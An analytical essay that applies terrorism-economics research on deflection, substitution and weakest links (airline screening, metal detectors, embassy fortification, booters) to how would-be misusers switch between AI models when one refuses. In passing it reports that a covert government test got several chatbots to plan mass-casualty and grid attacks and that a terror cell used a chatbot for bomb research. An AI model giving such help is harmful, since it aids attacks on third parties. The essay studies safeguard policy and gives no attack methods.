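Sandler and Arce, in *Terrorism* (2007), describe defensive measures as strategic complements when countries choose how much to do, rather than just whether to act. This means that when one country does more, the other does more too. Pre-emptive measures are strategic substitutes, because a strike by one country gives the other a reason to do less.

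According to *Counterterrorism* (Arce and Sandler, 2005), governments that can choose either policy tend to prefer defence, even though pre-emption would leave them all better off. This preference can disappear if terrorists single out one country. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) supposes that an American strike is worth 8 to the United States, the terrorists' favourite target, and 4 to the European Union. If the strike costs 6, the United States gains 2 by acting alone, so it acts and the Europeans free ride. The strike also reduces competitive spending on defence. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's formula, a strike that halves the threat T also halves what each country spends on defence.

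### When countries defend too little

Hardening also protects any foreigners in the country, a side effect that works in the other direction. A government that ignores this benefit may harden too little, especially if the terrorists on its soil mostly attack foreigners.

Sandler's example is Greece, where the group 17 November attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets. Between 1973 and the first arrests in the summer of 2002, it carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people. The arrests followed an accidental explosion rather than detective work. The case illustrates weak incentives but does not prove that they were to blame, because poor policing could have produced the same record.

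Whether a country does too much or too little to defend itself depends on which side effect is larger. If attacks abroad never hurt its own people, it has a strong incentive to divert them there. If its citizens face the same risk everywhere, their safety depends on other governments' defences, and all governments tend to do too little. Too much defence at home can also harm a country whose citizens are targets abroad. In 2000, 200 of the world's 426 transnational terrorist attacks hit American interests, and none of them happened on American soil. Sandler and Arce link this pattern to American over-defence, which moves attacks to places where the United States has little authority to stop them.

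The same reasoning applies to targets within a country. Sandler and Arce compare a business site with a tourist site such as an airport. An attack on the business site harms no tourists, so the business ignores the danger it diverts to them and spends too much on defence. An attack on the airport also harms business travellers, so defending it protects them but diverts attacks to the business site, and the airport may spend too much or too little. Tourists are scattered and have to lobby a government for protection, while officials can spend public money on protecting themselves. By the early 2000s, military and government sites suffered the fewest transnational attacks.

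A government may even gain from tolerating a terrorist group on its territory. Sandler and Arce describe tacit bargains in which a group operates freely as long as its attacks don't harm the host country. Such a bargain can undo what other countries achieve by fighting the group.

### Sharing intelligence without coordinating defence

Pooling intelligence can make the race worse if countries still decide on their defences separately. Suppose two countries tell each other what they know about which of them the terrorists would rather attack. Sandler argues that they will use the information to deflect attacks more effectively, and so will overspend even more. Economists call this a second-best problem, in which two policies are linked and fixing only one can leave everyone worse off than fixing neither.

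Jensen reaches a more favourable conclusion about sharing a different kind of intelligence, on how much damage the terrorists can do. In his model, each country has private information about this damage and knows that the other may have seen something alarming and will harden its defences. To avoid becoming the softer target, each country invests at a lower level of expected damage than it would if both had the same information. Sharing the intelligence removes this fear and often reduces wasteful investment, although secrecy can give a better result if both countries initially expected a weak enemy.

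The two results are compatible, because knowing whom the terrorists prefer helps a country deflect an attack, while knowing how strong they are helps both countries avoid needless spending. But Jensen also finds that each country has a reason to understate the threat, because it always prefers the other to stay poorly protected. Full information sharing is possible in equilibrium, but only if a country can verify what the other tells it.

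### When a neighbour's neglect makes care pointless

In the games so far, an attack hits the place the attacker chose. Kunreuther and Heal study dangers that can enter in one place and do damage in another. In their model, two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and probability q of loading one that explodes on the other airline's plane after a transfer. The airline that suffers an explosion loses L. Screening costs c and stops every bomb an airline would otherwise check in, but neither airline has time to screen bags transferred from the other.

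If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected loss of pL, so it pays when

c < pL

If the other airline doesn't screen, an airline that screens expects to pay c + qL. One that doesn't screen expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. Screening is the cheaper choice when

c < pL(1 − q)

The condition is stricter because a plane can be destroyed only once. If a bomb in a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway, screening the airline's own bags prevents no loss.

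Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, which gives these expected costs, with A's first:

| | B screens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **A does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If B screens, A should screen too, because its costs are 185 with screening and 200 without. If B doesn't screen, A shouldn't either, because its costs are 285 with screening and 280 without. Like the weakest-link game, this game has two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. The second costs each airline 95 more.

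With these numbers, this happens only when screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does, and above 200 neither does. Adding airlines hardly changes the range, because a bomb destroys only one plane. A computer virus, by contrast, can spread to every machine on a network. If ten computers face the same p, q and L, and nine have no protection, the owner of the tenth would pay at most 77 to protect it. With fifty computers, that figure falls to about 1.

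When one party adopts a safeguard, it can also lead others to do the same. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) give an example with three airlines, one of which passes on dangerous bags far more often than the other two. Screening costs each of those two 85 but is worth only about 71 to them while nobody else screens. Once the most dangerous airline starts to screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of them, so both start too. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. It suggests that a regulator with limited influence should concentrate on the party that endangers the others most.

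### Three kinds of weak link

People use the phrase "weakest link" for at least three situations, which differ in who gets hurt:

| | Shared harm | Deflected harm | Spreading harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of a dyke | Terrorists avoid a fortified embassy and attack a softer one | A virus enters through one computer and infects the network |
| **Who gets hurt** | Everyone | The weakest protector | The weakest protector and those connected to it |
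| **Effect of one party's extra protection on the others** | Helps them, unless someone else is still weaker | Endangers them | Helps them |
| **Likely failure** | Too little protection | Too much protection | Too little protection |

A real attack can combine features of these. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to Kunreuther and Heal, the bag containing it was checked in at Malta and travelled through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected it at either transfer. They presume that the bombers chose Malta because its security looked weak. Seeking out weak security is typical of deflection, but here the weak point was only the route to victims on another airline's plane.

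An attack's route and its victim are easy to confuse because they are the same when the target is a fortified embassy or a house with an alarm. Sandler writes that terrorists will probe airports until they find the weakest. If they then attack the people in that airport, better security at other airports has moved the harm onto those people. But if they only board a plane there with a weapon meant for another country, it has changed their route but not their victims.

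### The careless developer is usually the route

An AI model used in an attack is normally a tool, which the attacker chooses separately from the target. If Claude refuses to help a hacker break into a hospital and another model agrees, the victim is still the hospital, not the other model's developer. Claude's safeguard has failed to protect the hospital, but it has not redirected the attack to someone who would otherwise have been safe. Hardening a model therefore need not endanger others in the way that fortifying a border does.

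Economically, a safeguard is therefore more like pre-emption than a border fence, because one company pays for it and every potential victim may benefit. Countries can overspend on fences, but this argument gives no reason to expect developers to overspend on safeguards.

A safeguard can be worth much less to its developer than to the world. Let H be the expected harm from the misuse it blocks, r the substitution rate (the share of prevented misuse that reappears by another route), and s the share of the harm that the developer itself bears, for example through lawsuits or new regulation. The safeguard is then worth (1 − r)H to the world. If any AI disaster hurts the whole industry, the safeguard is worth only s(1 − r)H to the developer.

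Suppose H is $100 million, s is 5% and the safeguard costs $6 million. Even if no misuser finds another route, the developer gains $5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If 80% of the misuse reappears elsewhere, the world gains $20 million but the developer gains $1 million. These figures are invented, but they show that a developer may have too little reason to act even when misusers cannot switch models.

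The same weakness limits how far the airline model applies to AI policy. Airlines have a good equilibrium because each has its own planes to lose. If the total risk from an unscreened airline stayed at 30%, but only 2% fell on its own planes and 28% on the other airline's, screening would save an airline 20 of its own money and cost it 185. It wouldn't screen even if it were certain that the other would, so reassurance and tipping would no longer work. Kunreuther and Heal note that if the law made an airline pay for the damage it passes on, it would screen whenever c < (p + q)L, which here means whenever screening costs less than 300. They add that tracing a loss to its source can be slow and expensive, as it was after Lockerbie.

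Blame can move from one developer to another, unlike the attack itself. If courts and customers blame only the company whose model the attacker used, a developer that refuses a misuser avoids all blame, even if the misuser turns to a laxer rival. The rival is blamed instead, and this deflection gives it a reason to tighten its own safeguards. The kind of race that wastes money on embassies could help here because it would raise standards that are otherwise too low. It would work only on companies that care about blame and that investigators can identify.

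Sharing intelligence also looks safer among AI developers than among the governments Sandler describes. If one company warns the others about a user it has banned, the others can close more routes to an attack without diverting it to a new victim. The countries Jensen describes understate the threat because they want their neighbours to remain poorly defended, whereas a developer that would benefit from its rivals' safeguards may be tempted to exaggerate it.

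One exception would be a safeguard that blocked attacks on one country's hospitals but not on another's, which would deflect harm to the unprotected hospitals. A refusal can also push a misuser from a hosted model to an open-weight one, which no company monitors. Future victims may then get less warning than if the first developer had quietly monitored the account.

AI systems can also be harmed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Kunreuther and Heal's argument to AI agents in finance, where one agent's weak protection raises the risk to its neighbours and firms invest less in protection than would be best for all. The harm spreads from agent to agent, and the careless firm may well suffer from its own neglect. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, by contrast, the chatbot's developer can remain unharmed.

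### A pathogen, a cyberattack and a bomb

Suppose first that someone uses a model with weak safeguards to help make a contagious pathogen. An epidemic could reach every country, including the developer's own, so this case is the closest match to the dyke. The developer bears only a tiny share of the harm, but its government has a strong selfish reason to step in because its own citizens could die. The government may still do too little, since it has less reason to prevent deaths abroad, but the shared risk at least gives governments a reason to cooperate.

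The disease would also spread between people, which creates another incentive problem. Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination differs from baggage screening because people have less reason to get vaccinated as more of those around them do. A poison that doesn't spread from person to person doesn't create this problem, and its victims may all live in one place.

A cyberattack on one country divides governments' interests more sharply. In the Mexican case, the models came from American companies and the taxpayer records belonged to Mexicans, so the American government had less at stake than the Mexican one. Greece likewise had less at stake when 17 November attacked foreigners. A government might even tolerate a lax developer as long as the victims live abroad, as some host governments have tolerated terrorists.

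If Mexico secures its own networks, hackers may turn to a neighbour with weaker ones, as in Sandler's hardening game. If AI developers strengthen their safeguards, however, they help protect both Mexico and its neighbours. Governments could therefore spend too much on diverting attacks while developers spend too little on preventing them. Self-spreading malware would change this, because it could spread back to the AI developer's own country.

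A local bombing does almost all its harm where the bomb goes off. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. ChatGPT's developer is American, but the attack took place in India. The finding doesn't establish that the cell needed ChatGPT, and a stricter ChatGPT might have sent it to another chatbot. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the four platforms whose safeguards failed in GAO's covert test were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

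Deflection is easier to manage within a country than between countries. If guards at a monument lead a bomber to attack a market in the same city instead, one government is responsible for both places and can weigh one against the other. Sandler and Arce are more hopeful about domestic terrorism for this reason. But that government doesn't run the chatbot the bomber might use, and the company that does may be on another continent, where the bomb doesn't endanger its staff or neighbours.

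## What studies of terrorism and crime found about substitution

Researchers have estimated the substitution rate, or something close to it, for hijackings, embassy attacks, ordinary crime and paid attacks on websites, with widely different results. In one case the new attacks seem to have outnumbered the ones prevented. In others, protecting one place also made neighbouring places safer, which amounts to a negative substitution rate.

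### American hijackings

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners. There was one case in 1973 and ten more between then and September 1976. From 5 January 1973, the government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes asked how much of the fall was due to these searches.

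Landes used the Federal Aviation Administration's record of 143 hijackings and attempts since 1961. He related the number in each quarter to the hijackers' chance of capture, their chance of prison if caught, and the length of recent sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no capture rate to observe, so he filled the gaps with estimates. As a check, he looked at the number of days and flights between hijackings. Both methods showed fewer hijackings when capture was more likely and punishment more severe.

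A rival explanation was that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. Hijackings outside the United States had also surged, to 174 in the five peak years, and then declined. Landes used these foreign figures to measure the fad. He estimated that a fad half as strong would have reduced American hijackings in those years by 19 to 23, and that raising the chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have reduced them by 68 to 78.

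Landes then projected the pre-1973 pattern forward, assuming no searches and no further rise in the chance of capture. The projection gave 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place. (His summary puts the upper figure at 67, but his cost figures fit 60.) The searches cost a net $194 million, or $3.2 million to $4.7 million for each hijacking prevented.

The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to extradite or punish hijackers, which closed the most popular escape route. If the treaty caused all the extra captures after 1972, the searches themselves prevented only about 21 hijackings, and the cost per prevented hijacking could be as much as $9.25 million.

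Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers did something else instead. Many of them probably had no good substitute. In 1969, 96% of the offenders were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution at home, and a crime such as kidnapping a diplomat was unlikely to get them there.

In late 1971, a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner and parachuted from it with $200,000 in ransom. Seventeen others tried to do the same, and all failed. A change to the planes' rear doors then made the jump much more dangerous, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972. These hijackers wanted money and could have sought it in other ways, such as bank robbery, which an aviation database would not have recorded.

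### The switch to other hostages

Terrorists who hijack planes to bargain with a government could take hostages on the ground instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for such switches in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They examined six policies, including airport metal detectors, fortified embassies, and the Reagan administration's tougher stance, which produced two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986.

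A terrorist group has a limited budget. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler 2001) explains that a group gets the most from its budget when an extra dollar would bring the same expected gain from every method of attack. If metal detectors make hijacking more expensive, a dollar spent on hijacking brings less than a dollar spent on kidnapping, and the group moves some of its resources to kidnapping.

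Earlier studies had tested one kind of attack at a time. A test of hijackings alone would have called the metal detectors a success and missed any rise in kidnappings. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, a method that predicts several series together from their own past and from each other's. A version with only hijackings (h) and kidnappings (k) would look like this:

h_t = a_1 + b_1·h_(t−1) + c_1·k_(t−1) + d_1·M_t + error

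k_t = a_2 + b_2·k_(t−1) + c_2·h_(t−1) + d_2·M_t + error

The subscript t is the current quarter and t−1 is the one before. M is 0 until the metal detectors were introduced and 1 from then on. The b terms allow a quarter with many attacks to carry over into the next, and the c terms allow one kind of attack to affect the other. If d_1 is negative and d_2 is positive, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when the detectors were introduced, as substitution would predict.

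Because of the carry-over, the full effect takes time to appear. Suppose b_1 is 0.5, d_1 is −5 and kidnappings have no influence on hijackings. Hijackings are 5 lower in the first quarter, 7.5 lower in the second and 8.75 lower in the third. They eventually settle 10 lower, which is 5/(1 − 0.5).

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and sieges, as well as assassinations. Sandler later put the effect at 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations.

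Other hostage incidents replaced about 86% of the prevented hijackings. Including assassinations raises the rate to about 136%. Bocchino reports in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that Enders found a one-for-one switch, which left the total number of incidents unchanged. But the detectors also reduced threats and attacks on diplomats, so the total depends on which incidents we count.

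The estimated fall of 14 hijackings per quarter may also be too high. An earlier study by Enders, Sandler and a colleague put it at almost 11. Landes's counts suggest a similar fall, from about 15 hijackings worldwide per quarter in 1968–72 to between four and five afterwards. One-for-one substitution is therefore a rough estimate, and the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

Other attacks rose after the metal detectors were introduced, but it is less certain that the detectors caused the rise. The searches and the treaty with Cuba began in the same quarter, so quarterly data cannot easily separate their effects. The treaty could explain part of the fall in hijackings, but it gave nobody a reason to kidnap or assassinate. Other events might have, since Israel had raided Palestinian bases in Syria after the massacre of its athletes at the 1972 Olympics, and so a conflict behind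 many of the attacks was changing too.

There is also evidence that policies against hijacking reduced the risk of non-terrorist hijackings but not of terrorist ones. If so, part of the fall in hijackings came from people like the fugitives heading for Cuba, who had little reason to take hostages in other ways. Terrorists may then have given up fewer hijackings than the total fall implies, in which case substitution would explain less of the rise in kidnappings.

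Enders and Sandler found complements as well as substitutes. Complements are kinds of attack that tend to rise and fall together, so a measure against one can also reduce the other. Attacks on diplomats may be an example, since they fell after the metal detectors arrived, although the timing alone doesn't show why they fell.

### Attacks on people instead of buildings

The fortification of American embassies shows why counting attacks isn't enough. Before the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, terrorists attacked American diplomatic targets about eight times per quarter, compared with just over three times afterwards. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff rose, because attackers waited until their victims left the protected compounds.

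Most attacks on embassies had injured nobody, but an assassination by definition kills someone. If a wall prevented five harmless attacks per quarter but led to one extra murder, the substitution rate would be only 20%, but more people would die. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler similarly concluded that the shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of recorded incidents but increased the harm to people.

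Terrorists can also change the timing of an attack. After the American raid on Libya in 1986, attacks on the United States and the United Kingdom rose immediately, then returned to their old level within months. Enders and Sandler interpret this as groups bringing forward attacks they had planned for later, then needing time to replace the resources they had used. Someone who looked only at the lull during that time might think the raid had worked. Israeli raids on Palestinian bases did suppress terrorism at first, but it returned to its previous average within nine months.

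The American laws of 1984, which allowed life sentences for taking American hostages and offered rewards for information, had no measurable effect. Sandler suggests that terrorists expected to avoid trial in the United States, because most attacks on Americans took place abroad and foreign governments were unlikely to extradite people who might face execution. The laws added little risk to any method of attack, so this result is weak evidence of how attackers respond when a method does become harder or riskier.

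Attackers can also keep the method and change the tools. Sandler notes that terrorists responded to metal detectors by using plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid, and that news reports spread these ideas to other groups. Such inventions are a public good for terrorists. A safeguard may therefore become less effective over time.

### After September 11

Rich countries spent heavily on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists might have responded by moving to countries that could not afford such spending. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, tested this with 12,569 transnational incidents from 1968 to 2003. They left out 47 with no recorded location and sorted the rest by quarter, by region, and by whether the World Bank classed the country as low-, middle- or high-income.

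They modelled each series separately and allowed for two earlier changes, the rise of religious fundamentalist terrorism from late 1979 and the end of the Cold War in late 1991. For September 11 they included both a shock lasting one quarter and a permanent change in level. They had no figures for most countries' security spending, so they had to use the date as a proxy for everything governments did afterwards.

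Researchers found no general shift of terrorist incidents to poor countries after September 11. Low-income countries averaged 33 incidents per quarter in the nine quarters before the attacks and 26 in the nine quarters after. The average in high-income countries rose from 6 to 13.

Enders and Sandler report one exception, attacks in which Americans died or were injured. Their model estimates a lasting rise of 4.6 such attacks per quarter worldwide, 3.5 of them in low-income countries. But these attacks also became more common in richer countries. Multiplying their quarterly averages by nine gives these totals:

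| Attacks with American casualties | Nine quarters before | Nine quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-income countries** | 17 | 60 |
| **Middle-income countries** | 4 | 9 |
| **High-income countries** | 2 | 16 |

Low-income countries had 74% of these attacks before and 71% after. These figures look more like a general increase in attacks on Americans abroad than a simple shift from rich countries to poor ones, which should have reduced the number of attacks in rich countries.

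The evidence for a regional shift is stronger. The average number of incidents of all kinds per quarter changed as follows:

| Region | Nine quarters before | Nine quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| **Western Hemisphere** | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| **Africa, excluding the north** | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| **Europe** | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| **Middle East and North Africa** | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| **Asia** | 7.8 | 13.0 |

Enders and Sandler estimated that attacks with American casualties rose significantly in both the Middle East and Asia. They suggest that terrorists preferred to attack Western targets close to home, where they had supporters and did not have to cross guarded borders.

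However, tighter security in America can't explain most of the fall in attacks in the Western Hemisphere. Sandler's figures show only one transnational attack on American soil from 1998 to 2000, so nearly all the attacks that disappeared must have been in other countries. Terrorists might have attacked the United States more often after 2001 if it had not improved its defences, but counts of past incidents can't show that.

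The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, rather than substitution, could explain the higher figure for the Middle East. They created new grievances and brought many foreign soldiers and workers within easy reach of terrorists. The database excludes roadside bombs against coalition forces in Iraq but includes kidnappings of foreign workers there. Those kidnappings would raise the figure even if no terrorists had switched from targets in the United States.

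Whether a region appears to gain or lose attacks can also depend on which earlier years the analyst uses as a baseline. After September 11, the world average was 10% higher than in the previous nine quarters, but 30% lower than in the whole period from spring 1992 to summer 2001. The results differ because the last two years of that period were unusually calm.

### Why a hardened target may keep its attackers

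An attacker who values one target far above the others may stay with it even when it becomes much harder to hit. Suppose success against a famous building is worth 100 to a terrorist group, success against a market is worth 30, and both attacks cost the same. If the chance of success is 50% at the building and 80% at the market, the expected gain is 50 from the building and 24 from the market. If guards reduce the chance at the building to 30%, its expected gain falls to 30, and the group still prefers it. The group switches to the market only when the chance at the building falls below 24%.

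As better security lowers the chance of a successful attack on the building from 50% to 24%, no attacks move to the market, and more of those on the building fail. A strong preference for one target can therefore make hardening it more effective, provided the attackers keep trying and failing there. Once the chance drops below 24%, they all switch at once, so the effects of mild hardening may be a poor guide to the effects of strong hardening.

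Enders and Sandler use similar reasoning to explain why September 11 need not have led to a general shift. They add that a country that looks impregnable may become a more prestigious target, which would partly offset its defences. Rich countries may also have more targets, so an attacker who gives up on one target can find another nearby.

Whether attackers can switch methods also depends on what they want. The hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba relied on hijacking because no other method served their purpose. A group that wants publicity, ransom or the release of prisoners can get it from several kinds of attack.

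### How much good evidence exists

Few of the studies in this field are rigorous. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 documents on terrorism for evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. They found 354 that looked as if they might contain or discuss an evaluation, but only seven met the review's moderate standard.

Those seven studies contained 86 findings. For airport security, 12 findings showed fewer hijackings and 13 showed more attacks of other kinds. This fits the idea of substitution, but the 25 findings are not independent. One study could contribute several by reporting different outcomes or periods, and Enders and Sandler worked on more than one of the seven studies. The review shows that their result is consistent across their own analyses, which is weaker evidence than the same result from a separate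 team using different data.

Lum and colleagues also concluded that fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on these targets, despite the fall from eight attacks per quarter to three. Both findings can be right because the review's category covers people as well as buildings, and attacks on people rose.

The choice of outcome also affects official advice. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. This rating fairly summarizes the evidence on hijackings, but a government trying to reduce deaths also needs to know about the kidnappings and assassinations.

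More recent research still points to substitution. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) concludes from later studies that many counterterrorism measures have had unintended harmful effects, because attacks moved elsewhere or because the measures provoked a backlash from terrorists. Backlash attacks are extra attacks made in anger, not replacements for prevented ones, but the two are hard to tell apart in a count of incidents.

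### Ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more cases to study, because burglary and car theft are common and police can add protection in one district but not in a similar one. They call the movement of crime to unprotected places displacement. They also look for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, where crime falls in nearby places that received no extra protection.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Of the 574 observations of what happened elsewhere or to other kinds of crime, 26% showed displacement, meaning that crime shifted there, and 27% showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime fell there too. In the smaller group of studies with enough data to compare the protected area with other places, displacement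 to those places tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

Diffusion makes sense if offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends, as with hidden burglar alarms. Many offenders also act on opportunities close to home, and may not think a theft is worth a trip across town.

Differences between the offenders probably explain part of the gap between these results and the near one-for-one switch after the metal detectors. A terrorist group has a lasting goal, a budget and time to plan, whereas someone who steals an unlocked bicycle may walk past a locked one. Criminologists may also miss some displacement, because they mostly look in neighbouring streets and would not notice a thief who moved to another city or took up fraud.

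### Attacks for hire on the internet

Booters are a closer comparison with AI models. For a few tens of dollars a month, these websites flood a target of the customer's choice with internet traffic to knock it offline. When police close one, its customers can go to another and attack the same victim, just as a user refused by one AI model can turn to another and keep the same target.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police action with five years of attack records. Attacks fell significantly but briefly after a single booter was closed. Broader disruption had longer-lasting effects. Attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks after HackForums, a website where booters found many of their customers, closed its booter market. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the closure of several booters cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

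Substitution among booters (DDoS-for-hire services) seems to have depended on how many alternatives remained and how easily customers could find them. If only one booter closes, its rivals can take over its customers almost at once. Closing several together leaves fewer rivals, and closing the market where they advertise makes the remaining ones harder to find.

The records cover attacks rather than people, so they can't show whether the old customers came back or new ones replaced them. They also omit some techniques for knocking a website offline, so customers who switched to one of those would look as if they had stopped.

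### What raises or lowers the substitution rate

It helps to split the substitution rate into three factors:

r = s × f × q

Here s is the share of blocked attackers who look for another route, f is the share of those attackers who find one they can use, and q is the ratio of the harm they do by the new route to the harm they would have done by the old one. If 90% look for another route, 80% of them find one, and it does half as much harm, the rate r is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The rate can exceed one because q is greater than one when the new method is deadlier. A rate below zero needs a separate explanation, such as burglars overestimating how many houses have alarms.

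Motive has the most influence on s. A group with a long-term political aim will probably keep looking, while a casual thief often won't. Resources also matter, because a new method takes money and people. A group that has lost its funds or its camps may not be able to replace one kind of attack with another. This is why Sandler and Enders favour measures that reduce terrorists' resources, which should lower attacks of every kind. Walls and detectors make one method harder without reducing the resources available for others.

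Attachment to a target can raise or lower s. If attackers care about reaching one victim but not about the method, they will look for another method when one is blocked, and s is high. If they care about a particular method, or about a target that only one method can reach, they may have no substitute.

The number of close substitutes strongly affects f. A group that wants hostages can find them in planes, embassies, offices and streets. Cooper's imitators needed a plane with a rear door that opened in flight, and once no such planes were left, they had no similar way to escape with the ransom.

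Information also affects f, and it doesn't always help the attacker. News reports spread the idea of the plastic gun. Hijackings also became more frequent after several succeeded in quick succession, which suggests people learned from the news that the method worked. But hijackings to Cuba began to decline in 1970, as Americans learned how Cuba treated the hijackers, partly from some who had come home voluntarily.

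Skill affects both f and q. The hostage-takings that replaced hijackings were also complicated, and groups that could organise a hijacking could probably organise a hostage-taking too. A less skilled attacker may depend on a single tool or supplier and do worse without it. Skill also takes time to acquire, so the substitution rate may be low in the month after a new safeguard and much higher two years later. Estimates that cover only a few weeks, like those for booters, would miss any later rise.

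These conditions make it unwise to apply a figure from one field to another. Someone refused by a chatbot can switch to a rival in seconds, which suggests a higher f than for hijackers who would have to plan a kidnapping instead. But if the rival is much less capable, q may be low.

### What the counts leave out

Major terrorist attacks are so rare that chance can produce apparent trends. If a country averages two attacks per period and the attacks occur independently, it will have none in about 14% of periods, which could look like a success, and four or more in about 14%, which could look like a doubling. Real attacks often come in clusters, which makes the swings larger.

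Enders and Sandler used quarterly rather than monthly data, partly to avoid long runs of zeros, and switched to statistical methods designed for small counts when the numbers were very low. The two approaches sometimes gave different results. For example, the number of attacks with casualties in Europe fell significantly after September 11 under one but not the other.

Governments also tend to adopt several measures at once after a shocking attack, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Before the searches began in 1973, airlines had started to screen passengers who fitted a profile, and about 1,200 air marshals had flown on selected routes. Criminologists can compare a protected district with a similar unprotected one, but there is no comparable world without metal detectors against which to measure their effect.

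Unrecorded attempts are harder to deal with. Landes points out that screening catches some would-be hijackers before they board, so they never enter the record of hijackings. Others may not try once they hear about the searches, and if the searches deterred everyone, there would be no hijackings from which to measure the effect.

The terrorism database relies on news reports, covers only transnational terrorism, and leaves out guerrilla attacks on military targets. A group that switched from hijacking foreign airliners to attacking soldiers in its own country would appear to have stopped its attacks, and the measured substitution rate would be too low. The rate could also be too high if journalists reported more kidnappings only because they had become more interested in them.

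## How would-be misusers choose among AI models

Someone who gets a refusal from one AI model can take the same plan to another, whereas a hijacker who gave up on planes had to plan a different crime. How much misuse moves between models depends on what the other models can do and how hard it is to get help from them.

### A hundred people and two models

Let v be the value a misuser places on success. Each model j has a usefulness u_j, the chance that the plan succeeds with its help, and a cost of misuse c_j. The cost covers money, time and effort, as well as the risk that the developer notices the user and alerts the police. The misuser's expected gain from model j is

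u_j·v − c_j

The misuser picks the model with the largest expected gain, and gives up if no model offers a gain above zero.

Suppose the values that a hundred people place on success are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Misusing model A always succeeds and costs 20. Misusing model B also always succeeds but costs 40. Everyone who values success at more than 20 uses A, so A has 80 misusers and B has none.

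A's developer then strengthens its safeguards until misusing A costs 80. Misusing B costs only 40, so the 60 people who value success at more than that turn to B. Misuse of A falls from 80 people to none, but the world total falls only from 80 to 60. Judged by A's records alone, the safeguards would look completely successful, although 75% of the misuse they prevented at A has moved to B.

Suppose misusing B succeeds only half the time. It is then worthwhile only for people who value success at more than 80, and they do better by staying with A. Someone who values success at 90, for example, expects to gain 10 from A and 5 from B. So 20 people still misuse A, nobody misuses B, and the world total falls from 80 to 20.

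A less useful model can still attract every would-be misuser if it is easy enough to misuse. If B works half the time but takes only 10 units of effort to misuse, all 80 people switch to it when A becomes harder to misuse. There are then as many misusers as before, but half as many successes.

| | People misusing A | People misusing B | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A costs 20; B is equally useful and costs 40** | 80 | 0 | 80 |
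| **A costs 80; B is equally useful and costs 40** | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **A costs 80; B is half as useful and costs 40** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **A costs 80; B is half as useful and costs 10** | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Misusing a model pays for anyone who values success at more than c_j/u_j, its cost divided by its usefulness. The number of misusers in the world therefore depends on

min(c_1/u_1, c_2/u_2, …, c_n/u_n)

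The weakest-link formula applies here too, with each model's safeguards measured against what the model can do. A model that can't do the task is useless to a would-be misuser, however freely it answers. The weakest link is therefore the minimum among models capable enough for the task. It can differ from one task to the next, because almost any model can write a fake news story but few can break into a company's network on their own.

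The formula also shows when further hardening stops helping. If B is equally useful and costs 40, raising A's cost from 20 to 40 removes 20 misusers, but raising it from 40 to 80 removes none. If B is half as useful, every increase up to 80 removes more misusers.

Real misusers don't know these costs and chances beforehand. They have to try models out, which takes time and may attract attention. They can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

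Convenience may also matter a great deal. Terrorists have tended to prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. This preference could keep many of them using a familiar chatbot even when a laxer one exists, but it could also lead them to an open-weight model without safeguards if someone else has already set it up.

### How much safeguards differ

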